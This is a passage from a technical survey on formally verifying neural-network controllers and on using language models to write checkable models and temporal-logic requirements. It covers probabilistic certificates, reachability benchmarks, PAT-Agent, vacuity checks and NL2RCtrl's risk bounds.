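Goworek and colleagues also tested the two language models that Gross used. On Breakout, Kimi's networks scored between 19 and 68 and DeepSeek's between 2 and 12, while Astra's averaged 457. Kimi and DeepSeek's perfect record on Gross's tasks is therefore probably due in large part to how small those tasks are. The PRISM models are also public, and Gross can't rule out that the language models were trained on them.

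In Oksanen's study, networks with 253 parameters, written or repaired by language models, steered a real tractor along its path without human intervention. The evidence for these controllers comes from simulation, control theory and field tests. COOL-MC could not check them directly, because it needs a finite set of states and actions, and a tractor's position and steering angle vary continuously.

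### Checking the text itself

PCTL can also describe the text that a language model produces, without an environment. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, which treats each partial text as a state. From "The player won because", the next state might be "The player won because he" or "The player won because of". The transition probabilities are the language model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word).

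A language model has thousands of possible next tokens, so LLMCHECKER keeps only the most likely ones, adding tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. The remaining probability goes to a dead-end state. Generation stops after L tokens of text. A separate program scores every text, for example for sentiment or for its use of male and female words, and the requirement refers to these scores.

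With α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5, Mistral 7B used more male than female words at some point with probability 0.037, and more female than male words with probability 0.003. The chain for the first query had 255,085 states. Encoding it took over six hours, and building and checking it took another seven. In a copyright test that used the opening words of *Lolita* as the prompt, Gemma 7B produced a close match to the original within five tokens with probability 0.33, and Gemma 2B with probability 0.06.

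This approach avoids two weaknesses of the language-model policies above. It keeps the randomness instead of fixing a seed, and memory is not a problem because the state contains the whole text so far. But each added token can multiply the number of states by up to k, because a text only gets longer and never returns to an earlier state. A policy's chain can return to earlier states, which lets a few hundred states describe runs of any length.

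The dead-end state also limits what the results show. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or 33%. The other 67% covers unchecked texts, any of which could be biased, so the computed probability of reaching a biased text is only a lower bound, and a result of 0 doesn't show that the language model is unbiased. For the longest texts, which had ten tokens, Gross and colleagues lowered α to 0.6, which may leave as little as 0.6% of the probability in the part they checked.

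## Neural controllers in continuous and random environments

COOL-MC could not check Oksanen's tractor, because even one meter of track contains infinitely many positions, each a separate state. Random disturbances add to the problem, because if a gust of wind can have any strength, a single step can lead to infinitely many next states.

One solution is to divide the space into cells and represent each cell as one state in a finite model, which Storm or PRISM can then check. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes such formal abstractions, which come with a bound on the error from grouping states. The check has to allow for that error, for example by requiring a slightly larger distance from an obstacle. But dividing the space this way brings back state explosion. With 100 intervals per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000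 cells, and a drone with 12 variables has 10²⁴.

### A proof rule and a trained network

Abate's main subject is the "neural proof", a method that needs no finite model and combines a proof rule with a certificate. The proof rule is a list of conditions on a function of the state, and any function that meets them proves the requirement. The certificate is a neural network that meets these conditions. The hardware ranking functions follow the same scheme.

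Control theory has long used two such rules for systems without randomness:

- A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a resting point. It is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction.
- A barrier certificate proves safety. Its value is low in the initial states and high in the unsafe states, and no step leads from a low value to a high one. The states with low values therefore form an inductive invariant.

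As with the hardware designs, a learner trains the network on samples, and a verifier checks it on all states and returns any counterexamples for further training. The verifier, often an SMT solver, needs the system's equations. FOSSIL, a tool by Abate and others, automates this loop and can train a controller at the same time.

### Certificates for random systems

Suppose a robot has to follow a line, and x is its distance from the line in meters. On 90% of steps the controller halves x, and on the other 10% a gust of wind doubles it. The robot starts at most 1 meter from the line and must get within 0.1 meters of it without first drifting 10 meters away. This is a reach-avoid requirement, since the robot must reach a target and avoid unsafe states on the way.

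Four gusts in a row take the robot from 1 meter to 16, so it isn't safe on every run. A proof can only bound the probability of failure. A reach-avoid supermartingale does this. (A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.) To prove that the robot succeeds with probability at least p, the function V must meet four conditions, which Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, take from earlier work:

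1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every initial state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − p), its expected value after the next step is lower by at least some fixed amount ε > 0.

For p = 0.9, the function V(x) = x meets the conditions. It is at most 1 at the start and at least 10 in the unsafe states. Its expected value after one step is 0.9 × x/2 + 0.1 × 2x = 0.65x, an expected decrease of 0.35x. Outside the target, x is more than 0.1, so the expected decrease is at least 0.035.

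We can see why this limits the risk by following each run until it reaches the target or V reaches 10. Let q be the probability that V reaches 10. The average final value of V is at least 10q, because V is never negative. This average starts at 1 or less and never rises, so 10q ≤ 1 and q ≤ 0.1. With a general threshold of 1/(1 − p), the same argument gives q ≤ 1 − p.

The runs also have to end. The average starts at no more than 1, falls by at least 0.035 per step, and can't go below 0. The expected number of steps is therefore at most 1/0.035, or about 29, and at least 90% of runs end in the target.

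The true risk from 1 meter is much lower, about 0.00015. A steeper certificate gives a tighter bound. With V(x) = x³, the expected next value is (0.9/8 + 0.1 × 8)x³ = 0.9125x³, which is still less than x³, and V is at least 1,000 in the unsafe states. This proves that the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.999.

### Checking every state with finitely many cells

We could check these two functions by hand, but a neural certificate has no such simple formula. The verifier used by Badings and colleagues divides the space into cells and does one calculation at the center of each. It extends the result to the rest of the cell with Lipschitz constants. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. The fourth condition holds throughout a cell if:

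expected next value from the center < lowest value in the cell − τK, where K = L_V × L_f × (L_π + 1)

Here τ is the size of the cell, measured from its center, and the other three symbols are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system and the policy. The "+ 1" accounts for the state affecting the next state directly as well as through the policy's action. The tool also divides the possible disturbances into cells to get an upper bound on the expected value.

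A steep certificate has a large Lipschitz constant, so it needs tiny cells. In the robot example, a gust doubles distances, so K is twice the certificate's Lipschitz constant. For V(x) = x, K is 2, and cells near the target can have a τ of up to about 0.012. For x³, capped at 1,000, the slope reaches 300 near the unsafe states, so K is 600. Using x³ instead of x raises the guarantee from 90% to 99.9%, but the cells near the target have to be about 80,000 times smaller.

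Some of this steepness is unavoidable, because V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) between the initial and the unsafe states. In the example, these are 9 meters apart, so the Lipschitz constant must be at least 999/9 = 111 for p = 0.999 and at least 111,111 for p = 0.999999.

Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V. It only has to rise from 0 to log(1/(1 − p)), so over the same 9 meters the minimum constants are 0.77 and 1.5. The fourth condition becomes:

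log E[exp W(next state)] ≤ W(current state) − ε

W is the new network and E denotes the expected value. Since exp W is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, the guarantee is the same. In an example with p = 0.9999, the logarithm allows cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension.

They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer, even if the next layer barely uses the most sensitive neuron. Their method weights each neuron by how much it affects later layers. In one small network, this and a related improvement cut the bound from 10 to 4, the exact Lipschitz constant.

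In the experiments, the policy and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Each task had ten attempts of up to 30 minutes, and the table counts it as solved if at least eight succeeded. All four tasks have two state variables:

| Task | Highest probability proved without the improvements | Time for 99.9999% with both |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 seconds) | 42 seconds |
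| Linear system, harder layout | None (80% failed) | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 80% (721 seconds) | 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 seconds) | 137 seconds |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain. On the pendulum, it was enough on its own to prove 99.9999%, while the tighter constants alone reached at most 90%. The harder layout required both the logarithm and the tighter constants.

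The method becomes much slower as variables are added. With three variables, it proved a probability bound of 99.9999% for one system in under eight minutes, but only 99.99% for a planar robot. With four variables, it proved a bound of 99.99% within 90 minutes in half of the attempts. The learner adjusts the policy during training, so the proof applies to the adjusted policy, not the one the user supplied.

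### Larger systems and simpler checks

Several papers from 2026 remove the separate verification step. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on the certificate over whole cells and use the worst violation in each cell as the training loss. When the loss reaches zero, every condition holds everywhere, so the certificate is valid. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to barrier certificates.

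Kong and colleagues study systems that move in continuous time, with random disturbances acting at every moment. Their method works for up to five state variables. For systems with at least ten, they instead train the last layer of the network on samples. This gives high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the space. But the system may pass through that part, so the result is weaker than a proof that the controller is safe.

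Reinforcement learning might also produce a certificate with little extra work, because it usually trains a value function to estimate how much future reward a policy will collect from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, this function can be turned into a certificate for any LTL requirement that the policy meets with probability 1.

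For example, suppose a policy moves straight to a target, stays there, and earns 1 point per step while there. Each step of delay reduces the value of a point by 10%, so the policy's value is 10 at the target and 10 × 0.9ⁿ at n steps away. Subtracting this value from 10 gives 0 at the target, 1 at one step away, 1.9 at two and 2.71 at three, so the result decreases with every step toward the target. Each decrease is smaller farther from the target, which is why the theorem also requires a bound on the expected time to arrive.

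The experiments used exact value functions on a finite grid. A neural network trained on a continuous system would only approximate the value function, so its certificate would still need to be checked.

The largest systems certified so far are monotone, meaning that raising some variables now never lowers any variable later. In a monotone traffic model, for example, extra cars on one road never lead to fewer cars on another. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, found barrier certificates for a road network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, using a method that requires monotonicity.

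Monotonicity greatly reduces the number of simulator queries the check needs. Within a cell, the corner with the most cars on every road leads to the most cars at the next step, so one query at that corner covers the whole cell without Lipschitz constants. Under some assumptions about the cells, the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of variables.

The unsafe states must fit this structure too, so adding cars to an unsafe traffic jam must never make it safe. The method assumes monotonicity without verifying it. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system can have behaviors that the original lacks, which may prevent a proof. The result is impressive for traffic and similar networks, but it doesn't show that certificates scale to thousands of variables in general.

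### Training the controller and the certificate together

If a controller is trained first and the proof then fails, the failure gives little guidance on how to improve the controller. Joint training changes both networks until the conditions hold. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains how to do this with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs of networks and other functions.

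The verifier works on boxes, in which each variable has a fixed range. Simple interval arithmetic often gives loose bounds on a box. For example, if x is between −1 and 3, then ReLU(x) is between 0 and 3, and subtracting the two ranges bounds x − ReLU(x) between −4 and 3. The true range is −1 to 0, but interval arithmetic misses this because it ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

α,β-CROWN instead encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. Here ReLU(x) is at least x and at most 0.75x + 0.75. The expression is therefore at most x − x = 0 and at least 0.25x − 0.75, which is never below −1. These bounds are exact. If the bounds on a box are too loose to settle a condition, the verifier splits the box and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

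For stability, the condition doesn't need to hold on the whole box. Let g(x) be the next state under the controller, and let V be a Lyapunov function. The verifier checks that every x in the box meets at least one of these conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is still in the box

The thresholds ρ and κ are positive, and κ is less than 1. Any run that starts in the box with V below ρ stays in that region, and V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step. The controller therefore brings the system to its resting point from every state in the region.

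Li and colleagues compare two ways to train the networks. The counterexample-guided method adds states where the condition fails to the training data, as in Abate's scheme. It usually needs a carefully chosen starting point, and the trained networks can be hard to verify. Certified training uses the verifier's bounds in the loss. If the worst-case margin on a box is negative, gradient descent changes both networks to raise it, and the method splits any box where this fails. For a drone that moves in two dimensions, certified training produced networks that were five times faster to verify.

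### Enclosing all reachable states

Another approach calculates which states the system can reach, without needing a certificate. The tool starts with the set of initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the system can reach by the controller's next decision. It repeats this until the time limit in the requirement. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that period.

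The computed sets are larger than necessary, and the excess grows with each step. Suppose each step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees. The smallest upright square around the result has sides about 1.41 times as long. The true set stays the same size, but if the tool stores only upright squares, their sides are 1,024 times too long after 20 steps.

Reachability tools limit this growth with more flexible shapes, such as polygons with slanted sides or polynomials with an error margin. They can also split the initial set and follow each piece separately.

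Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The docking controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the unicycle's has one layer of 500, and the quadrotor's has three layers of 64. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers.

The table covers 11 of the benchmarks. Numbers are proof times in seconds, "violated" means the tool found a violation, "?" means it reached no verdict, and a dash means no reported result.

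| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | Violated |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| Same cart, sigmoid controller | 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Same cart, tanh controller | 4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | ? | – |
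| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | ? | 67 | 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | Violated | Violated | Violated | – |
| Cart-pole | 4 | ? | ? | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | ? | – | ? | – |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | Unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | ? | – |
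| Airplane | 12 | Violated | Violated | Violated | – |

The "more robust" double pendulum controller had to meet a tighter requirement than the other one. immrax also analyzed a slightly different system, in which the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This is why it found a violation on the single pendulum. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in one place and as a proof in another.

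The remaining benchmark is an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine small networks. Its requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools assumed the pilot follows a fixed rule, choosing either the middle option or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA and CROWN-Reach each found violations in five of eight cases and proved the other three. The violations are real, but the proofs cover only pilots who follow the assumed rule. JuliaReach tried only the middle option, proving two cases and finding violations in two.

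No tool solved the docking or cart-pole benchmark as stated. In docking, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. JuliaReach could prove it with the range of initial speeds halved. The cart-pole controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in the ten seconds the requirement covers, so the excess can build up over many steps. CORA took 227 seconds to prove a version with each initial range cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of initial states.

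Results on the quadrotor depended heavily on the method. CORA handled the whole initial set in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split it into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six varying variables had a range 100 times narrower.

How a controller is trained can affect verification as much as the choice of tool. The robust navigation controller was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard controller, which JuliaReach couldn't verify at all. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that training can make a proof much easier.

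The benchmarks, the hardware and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025. The main change was speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14. Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks and harder requirements for future editions.

### Certificates or enclosures?

The competition's requirements cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The quadrotor proof covers five seconds and does not rule out a crash after that. A certificate covers runs of any length, which makes it the better choice for a controller that must work indefinitely.

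Certificates also handle random disturbances better than enclosures, which assume the worst case. For the robot with the gusts, the enclosure reaches 16 meters after four steps, so the tool can't prove safety, even though the cubic certificate shows that at least 99.9% of runs succeed.

Enclosures work better than certificates for short tasks with many variables. CORA handled 12 variables in half a minute, while the certificate methods for general random systems reached about five with a full proof. An enclosure only has to follow the states reachable from a given initial set, but a certificate has to meet its conditions across a whole region. Computing an enclosure also requires no training that might fail, and the tools often find a real violation by simulation before attempting a proof.

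The two methods can also be combined. An enclosure can show that every run enters a small region around the resting point within a few seconds, and a Lyapunov function can then prove that the system stays there. The Lyapunov function only has to cover that region, and the computation of the enclosure can stop before the enclosure grows too large.

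## Turning a written description into a model that can be checked

The methods so far all start from something formal, such as an SMV or JANI file or a set of equations. Many projects start with only a written description. A language model can translate it, usually in four steps:

1. A person describes the system and its requirements in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a formal model of the system and turns the requirements into formulas.
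3. A model checker decides whether the model meets the formulas.
4. If it doesn't, the language model uses the counterexample to revise the model.

A mistake in step 2, unlike one in a policy's weights, can lead to a correct verdict about the wrong system, as happened with the buffer model that drained at 6 instead of 7.

*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 studies published between 2022 and April 2026. Only seven use a language model to write models for model checking. Two of the seven target NuSMV, and the others target Storm, PAT, TTool, Afra and a custom pipeline for business processes. In the Afra project, none of GPT-4's models compiled at first, and the researchers corrected them by hand before checking. At least three of the other projects send errors back to the language model automatically.

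In the wider set of studies, many researchers judged the generated models by reading them, which limited how many they could evaluate. Several found that language models were good at syntax but weaker at capturing the intended meaning. The newest language models in the review were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, each used in one study, so current language models may do better.

### PAT-Agent

*PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the translation between two language models. The result is a model in CSP#, which the PAT model checker then checks. CSP# describes a system as processes that perform events, and an event can have a guard and can change variables.

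The first language model, o3-mini, fills in a structured form with the constants and variables and their possible values, then the actions with their conditions and effects. Each prompt assigns a role, supplies the relevant part of the description, specifies the output format and gives rules, such as that no two names may clash. The language model then writes a plan in English, line by line.

The second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, translates the plan into CSP#. Its prompt includes a summary of the language's syntax, a list of common errors, and the most similar example from a small collection of plans with finished code.

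One of the examples is a car. The description of its engine states only that it turns on and off, that the car starts and stops driving, and that driving uses fuel. The planner has to infer the conditions for driving off. Slightly simplified, a first attempt could look like this:

```
[engine == on && motion == stopped && fuel > 0]
  start_driving { motion = driving; } -> motor()
```

The user also supplies properties and the verdict expected for each. For the car there are three:

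- The car never deadlocks (expected: valid).
- The car can reach a state in which the key is locked inside (expected: invalid).
- The car can reach a state in which it drives without a driver (expected: invalid).

PAT found a run that makes the third one valid, in which the owner starts the engine and gets out, and the car drives off. The repair step looks for the event most likely to be at fault, favoring events that come late in the run or occur often. It then suggests a type of change, such as tightening a guard for a safety property or loosening one for a liveness property. Here the fix is to add the condition that the owner is in the car. The loop runs for up to five rounds.

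Zuo and colleagues tested PAT-Agent on 40 tasks with 133 assertions in total. They took 26 tasks from PAT's library, eight from a dataset for the modeling language Alloy, and six from a textbook on concurrency. The largest check of each finished model visited about 66,000 states on average, so these are small systems.

| Setup | Tasks with every verdict as expected (of 40) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 15 |
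| Claude alone | 19 |
| o3-mini alone | 21 |
| Claude with repair but no plan | 24 |
| o3-mini's plan and Claude, no repair | 30 |
| Full PAT-Agent | 40 |

The language models working alone received the same syntax notes and examples. In the full system, the number of solved tasks rose from 30 to 31 after one round of repair, 35 after two and 40 after five. Five other pairings of language models solved between 27 and 34 tasks. The median time per system was 4.3 minutes.

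### What 100% success measured

A task counted as solved if PAT's verdicts matched the ones the user expected. The repair loop used the same assertions that later scored its results, while the language models working alone had one attempt. A fairer comparison is between the 30 tasks solved with a plan but no repair and the 19 that Claude solved alone, which shows that planning clearly helps. Adding repair raised the number solved to 40, but this mainly shows that the loop can reach a given set of verdicts.

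A model can match every expected verdict and still describe the wrong system. The tasks averaged only three or so assertions each. A car model whose only possible event is honking would pass all three of the car's assertions, because the car never deadlocks, locks its key inside or drives without a driver. There is no sign that PAT-Agent produced anything this extreme, but such a model would not lower its score. The user could rule it out by adding an assertion that the car can reach a driving state, with "valid" as the expected verdict.

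In a user study, 20 people with a computer science background, 70% of them new to PAT, each modeled four systems. Half used PAT-Agent, and the others could use anything else, including language models. The PAT-Agent group took 13 minutes per system, and its models produced the correct result on 97% of the reference assertions, compared with 17 minutes and 66% for the other group. PAT-Agent's users could inspect and correct the extracted variables and actions in tables, so these results reflect the tool combined with human review.

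### True because nothing happens

The honking car is an extreme case of a common problem. Suppose a description reads, "Clients can send requests once the server is ready. The server eventually grants every request." A language model might translate it into SMV like this:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  ready   : boolean;
  request : boolean;
  granted : boolean;
ASSIGN
  init(ready)   := FALSE;
  init(request) := FALSE;
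  init(granted) := FALSE;
  next(ready)   := ready;
  next(request) := ready ? {TRUE, FALSE} : FALSE;
  next(granted) := FALSE;
LTLSPEC G (request -> F granted)
```

The last assignment is wrong, because this server never grants anything, but a model checker will still report that the requirement holds. The variable `ready` starts as false and never changes, so no client can ever send a request, and "if there is a request, a grant follows" is vacuously true of every run.

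With the rule `next(ready) := TRUE`, requests become possible, and the checker finds a run with a request and no grant. Changing the last assignment to `next(granted) := request` then gives a meaningful proof. But a repair loop could instead block requests again, which would restore the "true" verdict.

The simplest vacuity check tests whether a request can ever happen. This is `EF request` in CTL, a logic that can state that some run exists. The formula is false for the faulty model. MELA, a tool presented in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026), adds this check automatically whenever NuSMV reports that such a requirement holds.

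Under a more general definition, a formula holds vacuously if some part of it does not affect the verdict. In the faulty model, the requirement still holds if we replace "F granted" with "false", so that part has no effect. *LASA* (2025) applies this definition to hardware properties written by language models.

IBM's verification group in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of requirements passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design. Vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

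Ben-David, Copty and colleagues point out in *Vacuity in practice* that some versions of the vacuity check take a lot of computation, and that engineers don't consider every vacuous result a problem. For example, a requirement about sensor failures is vacuous in a model that deliberately omits such failures.

A vacuity check can also miss a model that is merely too restrictive. If the model let clients send only one request per run, the check would pass, but the proof would cover very little of what the real server does.

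Learned policies can have the same problem, as with the planning policies that were safe because they got stuck. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) proposes a way to measure vacuity in learned policies.

### When the formula is wrong

Even if the system model is right, the language model can mistranslate the requirement. One misplaced bracket turns G (request → F granted) into (G request) → F granted. The second formula requires a grant only if there is a request at every step, so a server that receives a single request and ignores it still satisfies the formula.

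Some mistakes are easy to catch automatically. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses Spot, the automaton tool used in the neural ranking method, to reject formulas that are always true or can never be true. *LTLGuard* (2026) also checks for contradictions. It returns either an example run that satisfies the formula or a small set of conflicting requirements, which the user or the language model can use to correct the translation.

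The formula with the misplaced bracket passes both tests, because some runs satisfy it and others don't. An example run can expose the error. In a run with one request and no grant, the wrong formula holds and the right one fails, so a user only has to decide whether that run should be allowed. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), cited in *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026), use simple runs of this kind to validate translations.

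In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 58 requirements for nine Lockheed Martin aerospace systems, then compared the results with translations that engineers had written by hand. The checker worked on the systems' C code, so only the requirements needed translating. Of the 58 translations, 46 (79%) were logically equivalent to the engineers' versions.

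Only some of the other 12 were mistakes. Some had no handmade version to compare with, because LTL could not express the requirement. In others the language model was clearly wrong, for example when it wrote two correct assertions but swapped the requirements they belonged to.

Two cases are harder to classify. In one, the document oversimplified how three redundant signals vote, and the language model followed the document instead of the voting rule in the code. In the other, the engineers had assumed that an aircraft's weight is greater than zero, but the document never stated this assumption and the language model did not add it.

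The comparison also revealed a human error in one handmade model, where a counter that should have gone up by one was connected to a constant 0. This could have hidden a safety violation. Comparing two independent translations can therefore find mistakes in either one, but a person still has to decide which is right. Wang and colleagues recommend that people review the intermediate specifications, a step their fully automatic version skipped.

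The whole pipeline settled 27 of the 58 requirements, as many as NASA's tool CoCoSim. Most of the remaining cases ran out of time.

### NL2RCtrl: limiting the risk of a mistranslation

An estimate of how often translations are wrong would help when people can't review every one. NL2RCtrl synthesizes a controller from a written requirement and gives a statistical bound on the risk that the controller violates what the user meant. If it can't produce a controller within the chosen risk limit, it abstains.

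One method uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to translate the same requirement into a formula ten times. It discards invalid and contradictory formulas, groups equivalent ones, and ranks the groups by how often they occurred. It then joins the top k groups with "and" and tries to build a controller for the combined formula.

The instruction "after visiting blue, avoid purple" could mean that the vehicle must never enter purple again, or only that it must not go there on the next step. If each reading is written as a formula, a controller that satisfies both formulas is correct under either reading. Requiring it to satisfy more formulas makes it more cautious, but can make the task impossible.

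Bayat and Jungers choose k using a calibration set of 300 specifications whose intended formulas are known. For each k, they add up the cases in which the tool issues a controller but the combined formula doesn't imply the intended one. (If a specification has several phrasings, it contributes the fraction that fail.) They pick the smallest k that satisfies

(total + 1) / (300 + 1) ≤ α

where α is the chosen risk. With α = 0.15, the total can be at most about 44. If no k is small enough in risk, the tool always abstains. The guarantee is:

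P(the tool issues a controller and it violates the intended requirement) ≤ α

This is a joint probability, so it doesn't limit the share of issued controllers that are wrong. A tool that issued controllers for only 15% of requests could meet α = 0.15 even if every one of them was wrong. The last column below therefore divides the measured risk by the share of requests that received a controller:

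| Method | Controller issued | Issued and possibly wrong | Possibly wrong, among those issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no guarantee | 88.5% | 22.7% | 26% |
| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.25 | 89.5% | 22.9% | 26% |
| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.20 | 86.3% | 16.4% | 19% |
| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.15 | 84.6% | 13.5% | 16% |
| NL2RCtrl, α = 0.10 | 0% | 0% | – |

These results come from 826 test specifications for a vehicle that moves between colored regions. "Possibly wrong" means the combined formula doesn't imply the intended one. The controller may still happen to do the right thing, so the true error rates could be lower.

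With α = 0.15, the tool combines the top three groups. This makes the risk about 40% lower than with a single translation, while the share of controllers issued falls by only four percentage points. With α = 0.25, the only benefit is the guarantee.

The tool can't reach a risk of 10% because the ten translations often share the same mistake. For about 17% of the requirements, even the formula that joins all ten allowed behavior that the intended formula forbids. A remaining error rate of around 16% among issued controllers is far too high for safety-critical use. Obstacle avoidance doesn't depend on the translation, because Bayat and Jungers add it to every formula themselves.

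The guarantee also assumes that new requests resemble the calibration set. A different vehicle needs a new calibration, and users who phrase their requests differently could face a higher risk. "Intended" means the formula listed in the benchmark, and people had reviewed only some of the benchmark's pairs.

### Descriptions with fixed translation rules

Another way to avoid these errors is to write the controller in a language that people can read and a program can translate by fixed rules. Industrial controllers, which run factories and other equipment, already have such languages. CERN's tool PLCverif has been in production since 2019. It reads control code for Siemens devices and passes it to nuXmv or one of two other checkers, as *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) proposes a successor, and *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) covers ladder diagrams, a graphical language for the same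 kind of controller.

Robots often use behavior trees, which came from video games. At regular signals called ticks, the controller runs through the tree from the root. The leaves check conditions or perform actions, and each returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails or is still running. A selector tries its children in order until one succeeds or is still running. For example, a simple drone's tree has a selector with two children. The first is a sequence that checks whether the drone has reached its goal and, if so, requests a new one. The second chooses a direction to fly.

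*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates behavior trees into SMV for nuXmv. The tool can also generate Python code for the robot from the same file. Language models can write behavior trees too, and a person may find a tree easier to review than raw SMV.

A direct translation would use one transition for each node visited. BehaVerify combines a whole tick into a single transition, with each node's result written as a formula over the variables. Adding nodes then doesn't add states unless it also adds variables, larger ranges or random choices. This table compares the two translations inside BehaVerify, with times in seconds and a limit of five minutes:

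| Nodes | CTL, one transition per tick | CTL, one per node | LTL, one transition per tick | LTL, one per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3.5 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53 | 4.3 | Timeout |
| 2,055 | 2.2 | Timeout | 154 | Timeout |

The largest tree has only 8,200 possible states because its variables are a counter and a few yes-or-no values. Serbinowska, Robinette and colleagues (2024) reported that an earlier version handled trees with 20,000 nodes.

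### Neural networks in the leaves

A leaf can also call a neural network. BehaVerify usually runs the network on every possible input in advance and stores the answers in a table, so the model that nuXmv checks contains the table instead of the network. COOL-MC also keeps the network out of the model, but it runs the network only on the states that the policy reaches.

In one test, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons steered a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The drone and its goal can each be in 100 places, so the table has 10,000 rows. One network was right on all its training examples and another on 99.95% of them. nuXmv proved in under a second that neither network would steer the drone into an obstacle. It took nine seconds to prove that the first always gets the drone to its goal, unless the goal is inside an obstacle. For the second, it found a run in which the drone stops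 and never reaches its goal.

The table made the safety check much faster in earlier tests by Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*. For a 300-neuron network, the check took 0.07 seconds with a table and 153 seconds with the network's arithmetic written into the model. On a larger grid with 6.25 million input combinations, the safety proof took 29 seconds, but they stopped the liveness check after an hour.

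They also tried five of the ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. When they allowed 456,775 input combinations, building the model took almost two minutes, and they aborted the check after another ten. In a closed-loop version, they proved that the aircraft stay at least 200 feet apart, but only with heavily rounded positions and only at six-second intervals. This result is a proof of concept and doesn't contradict the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found.

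### A requirement nobody had written

Fixed translation rules don't help if an important requirement is missing. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) translates behavior trees into another formal language, Fiacre. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a drone example from that project in BehaVerify and checked that the drone stays within its height limits. BehaVerify took 87 seconds, while the Fiacre tools timed out after five minutes. On a rewritten tree that keeps its memory in shared variables, BehaVerify took half a second.

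They then added a requirement that the drone land when its battery is critical, and the tree violated it. A low battery can start a navigation task, which the tree resumes at the next tick without repeating the battery checks. If the battery becomes critical in the meantime, the drone keeps flying.

The rebuilt tree differs from the original because the two tools have different node types, but Serbinowska and colleagues attribute the flaw to the tree itself. The original specification did not require a battery check.

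## What a proof about a model says about the real controller

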